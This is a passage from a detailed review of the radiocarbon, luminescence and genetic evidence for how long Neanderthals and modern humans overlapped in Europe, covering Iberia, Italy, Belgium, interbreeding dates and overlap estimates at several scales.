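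Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues accept that modern humans arrived early on both coasts, and they found no sign of a natural barrier along the Ebro. Plant growth was lowest on the plateau of central Spain, so if anything kept the two populations apart, it was the plateau. Neanderthals left its northern part around 42,000 cal BP, and no Châtelperronian or Aurignacian followed. The earliest known modern humans in central Spain, at Abrigo de la Malia, date from between 36,200 and 31,800 years ago.

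The 6,200-year overlap in the south requires modern humans to have arrived early and Neanderthals to have survived late. Both claims are disputed, and few specialists defend them together. If the Ebro frontier hypothesis is right, modern humans arrived late and the overlap was short. It may also have been short if modern humans reached Bajondillo early but the late Mousterian dates are wrong.

Another possible late site is Cardina-Salto do Boi, further north in the Douro basin of northeastern Portugal. Luminescence dates suggest that Neanderthals were still there after 41,000 years ago. The change from Mousterian to Aurignacian at the site falls between dates of 38,400 ± 1,900 and 34,000 ± 2,000 years ago. Luminescence dating does not use carbon, so contamination by younger carbon cannot explain these late dates, but the errors are so large that the change could have come at almost any time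 between 42,000 and 30,000 years ago.

### A simulation of the peninsula

Shao, Klein and colleagues tried a different approach in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*. They used a computer model to work out where Neanderthals could have survived between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. The model first scores each square of land from 0 to 1 for how well its climate and terrain suited each population, based on the conditions at 99 known Middle Palaeolithic sites and 66 early Aurignacian ones. It then moves simulated people towards better land and lets their numbers grow by

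growth per year = r × ρ × (1 − ρ / (C × score))

where ρ is the population density, r is the growth rate when land is plentiful, and C is the highest density that the best land can support. At very low densities r turns negative, because people can no longer find partners.

Nobody knows r or C for Neanderthals, so the researchers tried three combinations and ran each 1,000 times with small variations.

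| Scenario | C (people per 100 km²) | r (per year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 0.05 | 2,000 to 3,000 people, who survive the cold phases |
| Middle | 2 | 0.02 | 500 to 1,500 people, about 600 in cold phases |
| Low | 1 | 0.01 | about 100 people in coastal refuges, who die out in 10 percent of runs |

The high scenario best matches the map of known sites. Shao and colleagues prefer something between the middle and low scenarios, because a population as robust as the high scenario's would not have died out. That reasoning is sensible, but it uses the extinction to choose the settings, so the model can't be evidence of when or why the extinction happened. The model does suggest that cold alone was not enough to cause the extinction, because with fixed settings, Neanderthals who survived the severe cold phase near the beginning of the period also survived the one near its end.

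The simulation places the last refuges on the Cantabrian, Portuguese and Mediterranean coasts as well as at the southern tip of Iberia, which conflicts with the view that only the south was a refuge. The Cantabrian refuge also conflicts with the radiocarbon dates, which show that the Mousterian there had ended by 45,000 cal BP. This is probably because the researchers used all 99 sites to judge what land suited Neanderthals, including some that Neanderthals had already abandoned. The simulation therefore shows which areas were habitable, and the radiocarbon dates are better evidence of where Neanderthals actually lived.

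Cardina is a fairer test because the researchers had not used it to set up the model, and both the high and middle scenarios put Neanderthals there. In the model, modern humans also reach northwestern Portugal by way of the Douro around 40,000 years ago. They usually don't get as far as Lapa do Picareiro, and reach it at about that date only when the researchers include the site among the inputs, so the model allows for an early settlement but adds no evidence for it.

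### Northwestern Italy

In Italy, the possible late refuge is a small area between the Ligurian coast and northern Tuscany. The Uluzzian, found above the Mousterian further south, is missing from every cave in this area that has intact layers. In *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*, Jacopo Gennai and colleagues redated two caves on opposite sides of a canyon in northern Tuscany. Excavators had emptied both by the early 1970s, so the team had to work from old notes and boxed material in museums.

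Four of the ten samples yielded very little collagen, and the team repeated the extraction using larger pieces of bone or tooth. One gave no more collagen than before, and the team did not redate it. The other three gave older dates than they had the first time.

| Sample | Collagen yield, first and second extraction | First date (BP) | Second date (BP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer bone, Buca della Iena | 0.5%; 1.4% | 36,090 ± 530 | 40,131 ± 763 |
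| Horse tooth, Buca della Iena | 0.2%; 2.3% | 37,460 ± 980 | 42,081 ± 984 |
| Horse tooth, Grotta del Capriolo | 0.4%; 0.8% | 35,450 ± 490 | 38,375 ± 621 |

The first extract from the deer bone was ultrafiltered and had an excellent carbon-to-nitrogen ratio of 3.13, but its date was still about 4,000 years too young. If the team had relied on that date, Neanderthals would have appeared to survive in northern Tuscany much later than they did.

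With the corrected dates, the Mousterian at Buca della Iena ended between 42,500 and 39,520 cal BP. The lower limit is imprecise because no later layer covers the sequence. The end date depends mainly on two bones from the same level, a giant deer bone without cut marks and a hyena bone with them. Both have plenty of collagen but only an indirect link to people. Hyenas used the cave as a den and left at least two-thirds of the marks on the bones in every level, while people left no more than 3.2 percent. A hyena could have brought in the giant deer after the last Neanderthals had gone.

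The dates from Grotta del Capriolo are less informative. They fall broadly between 50,000 and 40,000 cal BP but do not get older with depth, so the layers are probably mixed.

Gennai and colleagues conclude that Neanderthals lasted longer in northern Tuscany and Liguria than in southern Tuscany, where the Uluzzian replaced the Mousterian at Grotta La Fabbrica. They may be right, but the luminescence age of the last Mousterian at La Fabbrica, 44,000 ± 2,200 years, is too imprecise to prove it. It is also uncertain whether Neanderthals in northern Tuscany overlapped with modern humans in Liguria. The first Aurignacian at Riparo Bombrini, on the Ligurian coast near the French border, dates to between 43,400 and 42,000 cal BP. Modern humans could have been there for up to 3,900 years while Neanderthals still used Buca della Iena, about 200 kilometres away, or the Neanderthals could have left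 the cave before modern humans reached Bombrini.

### Belgium

Belgium is the clearest case where better dating chemistry showed a gap instead of an apparent overlap. Hydroxyproline dates place the end of the Mousterian bone tools about 3,200 years before the start of the Aurignacian ones, measured between the midpoints of the two ranges.

The evidence for the Mousterian end of the gap is stronger than the evidence for the Aurignacian end. Abrams and co-workers dated the end of the Mousterian from eight retouchers found in three caves. Some of those from Trou du Diable still have embedded stone chips that link them to Mousterian toolmaking. The early date for the start of the Aurignacian depends on one broken point from Spy. A point from Goyet is younger, at 40,200 to 37,500 cal BP, and so is a horse bone from Scladina, at 41,600 to 38,200 cal BP. The first modern humans with Aurignacian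 tools probably reached Belgium before the Spy point was made, which would make the real gap shorter than the measured one. Abrams and co-workers also accept that the last Mousterian tools may still be undiscovered.

Contact looks more possible from the Neanderthal fossils than from the tools. Devièse and colleagues calculated a range for the disappearance of Neanderthals from the region that overlaps by 1,500 years with the range for the first Aurignacian. The fossils are consistent with the tools, but on their own they would not have shown a gap between the last Neanderthals and the first Aurignacian. Abrams notes that no modern excavation in Belgium has found alternating Mousterian and Aurignacian layers, which does support a gap.

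A more serious difficulty is that modern humans may have reached Belgium before the Aurignacian. Excavators found tools of the LRJ, the industry with long leaf-shaped points, at both Spy and Goyet. In 2023, Abrams thought late Neanderthals had probably made them, which would leave the gap between Neanderthals and modern humans intact. Bones from Ranis have since shown that modern humans made this industry in Germany. If they also made it in Belgium, they were there before the Aurignacian, possibly while Neanderthals were still there. The Belgian tools come from old excavations with poor records, so they have no reliable dates. At Glaston in England, LRJ layers date to about 44,000 to 42,000 cal BP, but these dates were measured on whole collagen, which may make them too young.

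*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) describes Neanderthals and modern humans as overlapping in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, but also cites the bone tools as evidence against an overlap in Belgium. Both statements can be true, because northwestern Europe is much larger than the Meuse valley, where most of the Belgian caves lie. The bone tools show that Mousterian and Aurignacian toolmakers probably did not meet in Belgium, but they don't show whether Neanderthals met the makers of the LRJ.

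### The Caucasus and Russia

Reliable dates are scarce east of Germany. The best-known late Neanderthal site in the Caucasus is Mezmaiskaya Cave in southern Russia. Newer measurements overturned its late dates, as they did at Vindija and Zafarraya, so the evidence for a late refuge at Mezmaiskaya is gone. But dates from one cave are not enough to establish when Neanderthals disappeared from the whole Caucasus.

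Further east, the Neanderthals with the most complete genomes lived too early to show when Neanderthals disappeared there. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues give ages of about 120,000 and 110,000 years for two from Denisova Cave in the Altai mountains of Siberia, and about 60,000 for one from nearby Chagyrskaya Cave. Some archaeologists have reported much later Mousterian tools from near the Arctic Circle, but tools without human bones are weak evidence so far from any securely dated Neanderthal. Between Germany and the Altai, Neanderthals may have disappeared early or survived late, and the existing dates cannot show which.

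## What DNA shows about when the populations met

Everyone whose ancestry lies mainly outside Africa has about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA, because Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. The DNA that their descendants inherited gives a rough date for the interbreeding, whereas overlapping radiocarbon dates show only that the two populations could have met.

### Inherited segments as a clock

A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits one full set of chromosomes from each parent. When that child's body makes eggs or sperm, the paired chromosomes swap pieces, a process called recombination. If the descendants keep having children with modern humans, recombination cuts the Neanderthal DNA into shorter segments each generation.

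Geneticists measure the segments in centimorgans (cM). Recombination has a 1 percent chance of separating two points 1 cM apart in any one generation, and 1 cM is about a million letters of human DNA. If all the interbreeding took place t generations ago, then

share of segments longer than L = e^(−tL/100)

and the average length is 100/t cM. The table applies this rule to cases discussed below, with 29 years per generation.

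| Case | Generations since interbreeding | Years | Average segment (cM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oase man, Romania (usual estimate) | 5 | 145 | 20 |
| Oase man (longer estimate) | 15 | 435 | 6.7 |
| People of Ranis, Germany | 80 | 2,320 | 1.25 |
| Present-day Europeans | 1,682 | 48,800 | 0.06 |

Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The date of interbreeding between Neandertals and modern humans*, applied this principle to the genomes of present-day Europeans. They measured how often neighbouring Neanderthal variants occur together, because this association fades with distance at the same rate, e^(−tL/100). They dated the last shared ancestry to about 1,800 to 2,050 generations ago, or 47,000 to 65,000 years ago. Allowing for possible bias in the method widened the range to between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago. At the time, geneticists could not exclude the possibility that no interbreeding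 had taken place, because people outside Africa might have descended from ancient African populations that were closer to the Neanderthals' ancestors than others were. In that case, the last shared ancestry should be at least 230,000 years old, far older than the study found.

This dating method relies on maps of how often recombination happens at each place on the chromosomes, and these maps contain errors. Sankararaman and colleagues simulated interbreeding that took place 2,000 generations ago. When they analysed the simulated data with a crude map, they got an estimate of 1,597 generations, which a statistical correction raised to 1,926.

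Present-day DNA also reveals very little about how long the interbreeding lasted. Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, found that a single generation of interbreeding fit European genomes about as well as hundreds of generations did. Even with 10,000 perfectly measured segments of Neanderthal DNA, they could confidently distinguish extended interbreeding from a brief event only if it lasted about 1,000 generations. With genomes from people who lived only 50 generations after the interbreeding ended, 40 to 60 generations would be enough.

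Two studies published in December 2024 used such early genomes. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) compared Neanderthal segments in 59 ancient and 275 present-day people and concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA came from one long period of interbreeding between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the people of Ranis, whose Neanderthal segments are unusually long, lived 56 to 98 generations after the interbreeding, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years. Adding this interval to one man's direct radiocarbon date of 46,580 to 43,400 cal BP puts the interbreeding between about 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. This estimate is much narrower than the one from 2012 because the man lived so soon after the interbreeding, but it depends on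 his radiocarbon date. If his bone contains younger carbon, both he and the interbreeding are older than estimated.

Of the two ranges from 2024, 50,500 to 43,500 years ago is an estimate of when the interbreeding began and ended, a span of 7,000 years, while 49,000 to 45,000 years ago is the uncertainty in its average date. Both have a midpoint of 47,000 years ago. The Ranis people already had 2.9 percent Neanderthal DNA about 45,000 years ago, so the two results fit together best if most of the interbreeding happened in the earlier part of those 7,000 years.

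### Why the main episode does not date the European overlap

The Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) quotes Leonardo Iasi as saying that the period of interbreeding closely matches the archaeological evidence for an overlap in Europe. The interbreeding probably took place outside Europe, so the match does not confirm how long the overlap there lasted.

People in East Asia and Europe inherited Neanderthal DNA from the same episode of interbreeding, so it must have involved their common ancestors. In Live Science's *Neanderthals and humans interbred 47,000 years ago for nearly 7,000 years*, Chris Stringer describes western Asia as a likely place for modern humans leaving Africa to have met Neanderthals. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* also favours the Middle East. This location is an inference from archaeology and geography,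 since the lengths of Neanderthal DNA segments don't show where the populations met.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the Neanderthal DNA in present-day people is slightly more similar to a Neanderthal genome from Vindija in Croatia than to one from Goyet in Belgium. They infer that most of the interbreeding took place outside northwestern Europe. The difference is statistically significant only when they pool all the present-day genomes, and it does not rule out southeastern Europe as the location.

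The episode also ended when the ancestors of present-day people stopped having children with Neanderthals, perhaps because they had moved away, which need not be when the two populations stopped overlapping. Neanderthals lived on in Europe for some 3,000 years after the episode ended 43,500 years ago.

The interbreeding episode also cannot be used to test the earliest proposed arrival of modern humans, at Grotte Mandrin about 54,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues conclude that modern humans who lived outside Africa more than about 50,000 years ago did not belong to the population that interbred with Neanderthals in that episode. If the age of the Mandrin child is right, the child belonged to another group, and any meeting with Neanderthals there left no known trace in later people.

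### A recent Neanderthal ancestor at Oase

The best genetic evidence of late contact in Europe comes from a man found at Peştera cu Oase, a cave in Romania. He lived between about 42,000 and 37,000 years ago, and 6 to 9 percent of his DNA came from Neanderthals. *Midfacial Morphology and Neandertal–Modern Human Interbreeding* gives the usual interpretation, that he had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back. That is about 115 to 175 years before his lifetime.

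The amount of Neanderthal DNA fits the shorter end of this estimate. An ancestor four generations back contributes 1/16 of a person's DNA on average, or about 6 percent, and the main episode would add another 2 or 3 percent. An ancestor six generations back contributes less than 2 percent, so the man would probably have needed more than one such ancestor. Sümer and colleagues put his Neanderthal ancestors further back, probably within the last 10 to 20 generations. He must then have had several, because one ancestor ten generations back contributes only about 0.1 percent.

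On either estimate, Neanderthals and modern humans were having children together within about 600 years of the man's lifetime. This conclusion does not depend on who made any stone tool or on whether a cave's layers were disturbed. It also helps check when Neanderthals disappeared without dating a Neanderthal bone. With IntCal20, the man's 68 percent date range is 41,180 to 39,190 cal BP, so Neanderthals were probably still living where his ancestors could meet them around 42,000 to 40,000 years ago. If his bone contains younger carbon, both he and his Neanderthal ancestor lived earlier.

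The genome cannot show where the ancestor lived, since a family can move a long way in a century or more. It also cannot show how long the two populations had been neighbours, because a single meeting could explain an ancestor four generations back.

The modern humans at Bacho Kiro had recent Neanderthal ancestors too, according to *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry*. But Sümer and colleagues found no sign that the ancestors of the Ranis people or the Zlatý kůň woman interbred with Neanderthals again after the main episode. These people belonged to a population with only about 300 breeding members. The researchers suggest that it was too small, or spent too little time in Europe, to mix with Neanderthals there.

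### Twenty-seven Neanderthals from Belgium and France

If the populations mixed regularly in Europe, some of the last Neanderthals should have had modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested this with the largest genetic sample of late Neanderthals so far, 27 individuals from ten sites in Belgium and France. All lived less than about 52,500 years ago.

In most samples, less than 1 percent of the DNA matched the human genome, and much of that came from people who had handled the bones. The team therefore restricted most of its analyses to fragments with the chemical damage typical of ancient DNA. One bone from Goyet was far better preserved and yielded a high-quality genome of a Neanderthal who lived about 45,000 years ago.

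Ten of the Neanderthals had enough DNA to search for segments from modern humans. Four had possible segments, the longest of which was 0.41 centimorgans (cM). If the two populations had interbred at all since modern humans first reached Europe, at most 500 generations earlier, the team expected to find several segments longer than 1 cM. The short segments probably date from much older contact, or from the common ancestors of the two populations.

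The test is much more sensitive to recent ancestors than to distant ones. It would easily have found a modern human ancestor as recent as the Oase man's Neanderthal ancestor. By the formula for segment lengths, about one segment in 150 is still longer than 1 cM after 500 generations. A Neanderthal with 3 percent modern human DNA from interbreeding that long ago would have roughly seven such segments, but one with 0.3 percent would probably have none. The test could also have missed a few isolated children of mixed parentage born many generations earlier, because most distant descendants of one person inherit none of that person's DNA.

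Ten genomes are also too few to rule out contact. If a quarter of the region's Neanderthals had recent modern human ancestors, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6 percent of the time. These ten were not a random sample, since many of the bones come from Goyet, where the Neanderthals were victims of cannibalism and, judging by the chemistry of their bones, had not grown up locally.

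Modern humans reached northwestern Europe about 47,000 years ago, according to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, but the securely dated modern human bones nearest to the Belgian caves are from Ranis, nearly 500 kilometres to the east. The Belgian Neanderthals may never have had modern human neighbours, which would fit the gap between the last Mousterian and first Aurignacian bone tools in Belgium. However, the two populations could also have lived side by side without having children together.

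Geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 of the sequenced modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago have Neanderthal DNA, and four had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 4 to 10 generations. If recent mixed ancestry had been equally common in both populations, all four cases would fall among the modern humans by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the four come from just two caves, Oase and Bacho Kiro.

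Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several explanations for the imbalance. Children of mixed couples may have grown up mainly in modern human groups, so their DNA would not appear in Neanderthal bones. They may have been less healthy or fertile in one population than in the other, or mate choice may have been uneven. Neanderthals were also widespread when the two populations first interbred, so modern human DNA may have reached only a few local Neanderthal groups, while the mixed modern human population later spread across Eurasia.

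### Inbreeding and harmful mutations

Researchers can also use the same genomes to test whether Neanderthals were already in genetic decline when modern humans arrived. When parents are closely related, their child has long stretches of DNA in which both copies are identical. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* reports such stretches in up to a third of the genome in Neanderthals from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia. The high-quality Goyet genome has no excess of stretches longer than 10 cM, so this individual's parents were not close relatives. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no relatives up to the third degree, such as first cousins, among the individuals they could compare.

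They conclude that Neanderthals in Belgium and France lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in Siberia. The evidence on inbreeding comes mainly from one Goyet individual, although the Vindija genome shows a similar pattern. Some modern humans of the time showed similar signs of inbreeding. Sümer and colleagues found that long identical stretches make up 5.2 percent of the Ranis man's genome and 7.2 percent of the Zlatý kůň woman's, compared with 7.0 percent of the Vindija Neanderthal's.

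Natural selection is also less effective at removing harmful mutations in small populations. If a build-up of these mutations had driven Neanderthals to extinction, later Neanderthal genomes should contain more of them than earlier ones. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures and found no significant difference (p = 0.10, 0.08 and 0.65). With so few good genomes, a modest change could have gone undetected, but the result is evidence against a steady build-up as the main cause of extinction. Neanderthals may still have been less healthy than modern humans, because they may have carried a heavier burden of harmful mutations all along.

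In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child. They found that nearly all late European Neanderthals belonged to one maternal branch that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Their model also shows a sharp fall in the breeding population before the Neanderthals disappeared.

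### Dating a bone from its own DNA

DNA can sometimes correct a radiocarbon date. Radiocarbon dating failed on the Zlatý kůň skull, probably because animal glue had contaminated it. But Sümer and colleagues found that the woman whose skull it was had been a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two people from Ranis, 230 kilometres away. She lived within 15 generations, or about 435 years, of a Ranis man whose remains have been dated, so she must also have lived about 45,000 years ago.

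At Goyet, one Neanderthal bone has a radiocarbon age of 37,000 to 36,000 cal BP, which would make it one of the latest in Europe. Its mitochondrial DNA is identical to that of another Goyet bone, dated to 43,000 to 42,000 cal BP. Fotiadou and colleagues therefore think the younger date is wrong, probably because of varnish. Identical mitochondrial DNA is weaker evidence that two individuals lived at about the same time than a close family relationship would be, because mitochondrial DNA can pass unchanged from mother to child for many generations.

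When a genome has no well-dated relative, researchers usually estimate its age by counting mutations. Someone who died long ago had less time to accumulate them than someone alive today, so researchers can estimate the genome's age from the difference. The results are imprecise. The high-quality Goyet genome gives an average of 46,000 years, but the middle half of the estimates from individual chromosomes ranges from 64,000 to 34,000 years.

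### Thorin and the Couvin tooth

DNA and radiocarbon give very different ages for two Neanderthals. One is Thorin, the adult from Grotte Mandrin in southern France, and the other is a child known from a milk molar found at Couvin in Belgium. Both belong to an old maternal branch whose other members mostly lived more than 57,000 years ago.

| Neanderthal | Radiocarbon age (cal BP) | Age from mitochondrial DNA alone | Age from DNA and radiocarbon combined |
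|---|---|---|---|
| Thorin, Mandrin | 53,000–48,000 | over 100,000 | 49,140 (66,430–30,070) |
| Couvin | 49,660–44,170 | over 100,000 | 69,050 (89,680–50,450) |

The combined age for Thorin does not confirm the radiocarbon date, because that date is one of the model's inputs. For Couvin, the conflict remains even in the combined model.

The radiocarbon dates may be too young. Both are close to the limit of the method, where contamination with about 0.3 percent modern carbon would make a 100,000-year-old bone appear roughly 50,000 years old. The Couvin date comes from several animal bones in the same layer as the tooth, so the tooth could also be older than the layer. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues consider this unlikely, given where excavators found the tooth.

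The genetic ages may instead be too old. Mitochondrial DNA is so short that a chance shortage of mutations on one branch can add tens of thousands of years to the estimated age, and the estimates for these two Neanderthals depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A Neanderthal from Les Cottés in France, who belongs to a different old branch, has a similar mismatch between a genetic age of 64,000 years and a direct radiocarbon date of about 43,000, although the genetic range is wide enough to include the radiocarbon date. This makes a problem with dating isolated branches more plausible than separate radiocarbon errors at three sites, but not certain.

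If the radiocarbon dates are right, an old Neanderthal lineage survived alongside the more common one. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction* (Slimak, Vimala and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Thorin's lineage separated from other late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago and then spent some 50,000 years without mixing with them, although the two groups lived in neighbouring regions. But if Thorin lived 100,000 years ago, his lineage had been separate for only about 5,000 years by then.

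Hawks argues in *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals* that headlines about "50,000 years of isolation" rest on a misunderstanding of what genetic variation can show. The Couvin tooth is another reason for caution, because it shows that the same maternal branch was also present in Belgium, a little over 600 kilometres from Mandrin. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest that the branch may have been widespread in western Europe. They have only mitochondrial DNA from Couvin, so they cannot tell whether the child's other ancestors belonged to the common late Neanderthal population.

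The date of the Neanderthals' disappearance is the same whichever ages are correct for Thorin and Couvin, because both lived thousands of years before it. But Thorin is part of the evidence that Neanderthals returned to Mandrin after the first modern humans had left. If he lived 100,000 years ago, the case for their return would depend on the Neanderthal teeth from layers C and D.

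## How long the overlap was, at three scales

Published estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped range from zero to about 14,000 years. Many are compatible because they cover areas of different sizes and count from different events. The continental overlap is the time when both populations lived somewhere in Europe, a regional overlap is when both lived in one region, such as Belgium, and a local overlap is when they lived close enough to meet.

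| Area and study | Start | End | Calibration curve | Method | Overlap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, earliest claim (Djakovic and colleagues) | Child's tooth at Mandrin | Last Neanderthals | None for the start | Luminescence for the start, then subtraction | about 14,000 |
| Europe (Higham and colleagues) | First Uluzzian at Cavallo | Last Mousterian and Châtelperronian | IntCal13, with a marine curve for Cavallo | Bayesian boundaries | 2,600–5,400 |
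| Europe (Bard and colleagues) | Oldest human bone at Bacho Kiro | Saint-Césaire Neanderthal | IntCal20 | Subtraction of two dates | 3,960 ± 710 |
| France and northern Spain (Djakovic and colleagues) | First Protoaurignacian | Last dated Neanderthals, or last Châtelperronian | IntCal20 | Optimal linear estimation | 1,400–2,900 |
| Warm southern Iberia (Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, 2022) | First Aurignacian | Last Mousterian | IntCal20 | Bayesian boundaries | about 6,200 |
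| Cantabrian Spain (Marín-Arroyo and colleagues) | First Aurignacian | Last Châtelperronian | IntCal13 | Bayesian boundaries | 90 (from a 1,750-year overlap to a 1,400-year gap) |
| Belgium (Abrams and colleagues) | First Aurignacian bone tools | Last Mousterian bone tools | IntCal20 | Hydroxyproline dating | none; a gap of at least 800 |
| Grotte Mandrin (Vandevelde) | First modern human fire | Last Neanderthal fire before it | Not needed | Soot films | none; a gap of about 1 |

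The length of the overlap depends most on which event marks its start. If the last Neanderthals died 40,000 years ago, the continental overlap is 14,000 years counted from the Mandrin tooth, 7,500 from the oldest bones at Ranis and about 5,200 from the oldest bone at Bacho Kiro. Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?* gives at least 2,600 and perhaps 7,000 years for Europe, which excludes Mandrin. With the same end date, the overlap in France and northern Spain is about 2,300 years, counted from the first Protoaurignacian about 42,300 years ago.

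The choice of end event usually matters less. In France and northern Spain, ending the overlap with the last Châtelperronian instead of the last dated Neanderthals adds 660 to 980 years. Southern Iberia is the exception, because its disputed late dates put the end of the Mousterian more than 5,000 years later than in the cooler Mediterranean zone.

A new calibration curve or a different chemical treatment of samples can also change an estimate by a thousand years or more. The IntCal20 curve did so for the gap between Bacho Kiro and Saint-Césaire, and hydroxyproline dating did so for Belgium.

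### Sixteen regions

Djakovic and colleagues regard the continental overlap as established but call convincing evidence of coexistence within any region "highly elusive". Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues looked for regional overlaps across most of the continent in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* (2023). They collected 1,544 dates and divided Europe into 16 regions by climate, plant growth and prey animals. They attributed the Mousterian and Châtelperronian to Neanderthals and the Uluzzian and Aurignacian to modern humans. They left out the early modern human layer at Mandrin because it is too old for radiocarbon dating.

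The team ran its Bayesian models twice, the second time using only dates from objects with signs of human handling, such as cut-marked bones and charcoal from hearths. For nine of the regions, the table shows the difference between the most probable dates within each run.

| Region | Broad selection of dates | Strict selection of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rhône basin | 9,500-year overlap | 2,400-year overlap |
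| Lower Danube | 7,900-year overlap | 6,100-year overlap |
| Upper Danube | 7,000-year overlap | 3,300-year overlap |
| Southern Mediterranean Iberia | 6,000-year overlap | 6,000-year overlap |
| Aquitaine | 4,800-year overlap | 2,300-year overlap |
| Liguria | 1,000-year overlap | 900-year overlap |
| Carpathians | 2,400-year gap | 3,800-year gap |
| Southern Balkans | 5,600-year gap | 5,600-year gap |
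| Britain | 1,200-year gap | 7,200-year gap |

The stricter selection shortens the overlap in the Rhône basin, the longest of any region in the study, by 7,000 years to 2,400, so most of it depended on objects that people may never have touched. Even the remaining overlap is uncertain. At 95 percent probability, modern humans arrived there between 50,140 and 41,310 years ago and Neanderthals disappeared between 42,010 and 33,440 years ago, so Neanderthals may have disappeared shortly before modern humans arrived. The overlap in the lower Danube is more secure, because even with the stricter selection, the range for modern humans' arrival ends 2,000 years before the range for Neanderthals' disappearance begins. It still assumes that the makers can be identified from their tools.

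A strict selection of dates can also be misleading. In Britain, it changes the estimated arrival of modern humans from about 42,200 to 36,200 years ago, probably because too few dates remain to show when they first arrived.

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues found longer overlaps in regions that could support more small and medium-sized prey. They suggest that plentiful food eased competition and so delayed the Neanderthals' disappearance, though they warn that a correlation does not establish a cause. Another possible explanation is that regions with more prey could feed more people, who would have left more sites. With more sites to date, archaeologists are more likely to find both an early modern human layer and a late Neanderthal one, so the measured overlap would be longer even if the real one was the same everywhere.

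Both populations could also have lived in the same region without meeting. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues point out that most sites have a break between the last Neanderthal layer and the first modern human one, and that living in different places may have helped the two populations share a region. *Neandertales y humanos modernos pudieron cruzarse en un rincón muy concreto* (Parolari, 2026) describes a computer model of Iberia in which the two populations coincided in only a small share of the simulated scenarios, usually near the Cantabrian coast.

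### Ten valleys

A long continental overlap can consist of short local ones. In an invented example, ten valleys lie in a row from east to west, and Neanderthals live in all of them. Modern humans enter the easternmost valley 45,000 years ago and move into the next one every 500 or 600 years. In each valley, the last Neanderthals disappear a century after modern humans arrive.

| Region | Modern humans arrive in each valley (years ago) | Last Neanderthals in the region (years ago) | Regional overlap (years) |
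|---|---|---|---|
| East, valleys 1–3 | 45,000; 44,500; 44,000 | 43,900 | 1,100 |
| Centre, valleys 4–7 | 43,400; 42,900; 42,300; 41,800 | 41,700 | 1,700 |
| West, valleys 8–10 | 41,200; 40,700; 40,100 | 40,000 | 1,200 |

Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 5,000 years across the continent, for 1,100 to 1,700 years within individual regions, and for 100 years in each local area. For four-fifths of those 5,000 years, no valley contained both populations.

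If the two populations had shared every valley for the whole 5,000 years, this map would still have the same oldest modern human date and the same youngest Neanderthal date. Dates from each valley could distinguish that history from the one mapped here, in which modern humans reach the west almost 5,000 years later than the east. But they could not measure how long the two populations overlapped in any one valley. Even a good radiocarbon date from this period has an error of 200 to 300 years, so the dates can't distinguish a century of coexistence from a gap of a century or two when the valley was empty.

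Neanderthals had apparently left some regions of Europe long before modern humans arrived. The best evidence on the local scale comes from sources other than radiocarbon, including the soot at Grotte Mandrin and the Oase man's DNA, but we can't tell from either how long the two populations were neighbours.

### Generations and growth rates

The 1,400 to 2,900 years estimated for France and northern Spain are roughly 50 to 115 generations, at 25 to 29 years per generation. A century in one of the invented valleys is about four generations. Over 50 generations, one population can replace another because of a difference in birth or death rates too small for anyone to notice.

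Suppose that both populations live in the same area, and that the modern human population's yearly growth rate is always higher than the Neanderthals' by s. If R is the number of modern humans per Neanderthal, then after t years

R(t) = R(0) × e^(st)

To go from 1 modern human per 99 Neanderthals to 99 per 1, R must increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so

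t = 9.2 / s

The table gives the difference that each duration requires.

| Time from 1:99 to 99:1 (years) | s (per year) | Extra growth per 25-year generation | Time for R to double (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | tenfold | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.46% | 12% | 150 |
| 4,000 | 0.23% | 6% | 300 |
| 14,000 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 1,060 |

If the replacement took 2,000 years, modern human numbers could have stayed level while every 1,000 Neanderthals left about 890 in the next generation. Replacement within a century would require a tenfold difference per generation, which births alone cannot produce. If modern humans did replace Neanderthals in a valley that fast, they must have moved in from elsewhere in large numbers, or the Neanderthals must have left or died quickly.

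These rates are rough, partly because archaeologists are unlikely to find a population that makes up 1 percent of the people in a region. If they find only populations above 10 percent, the observed overlap covers the shift from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes 4.4/s years. An observed overlap of 2,000 years then requires a difference of only 0.22 percent a year.

The formula also assumes that the two populations were mixed across the whole area. On the map of ten valleys, the 5,000 years depend on how long modern humans waited before entering the next valley. Putting 5,000 years into the formula would give a growth difference of 0.18 percent, which is unrelated to what happened in any valley.

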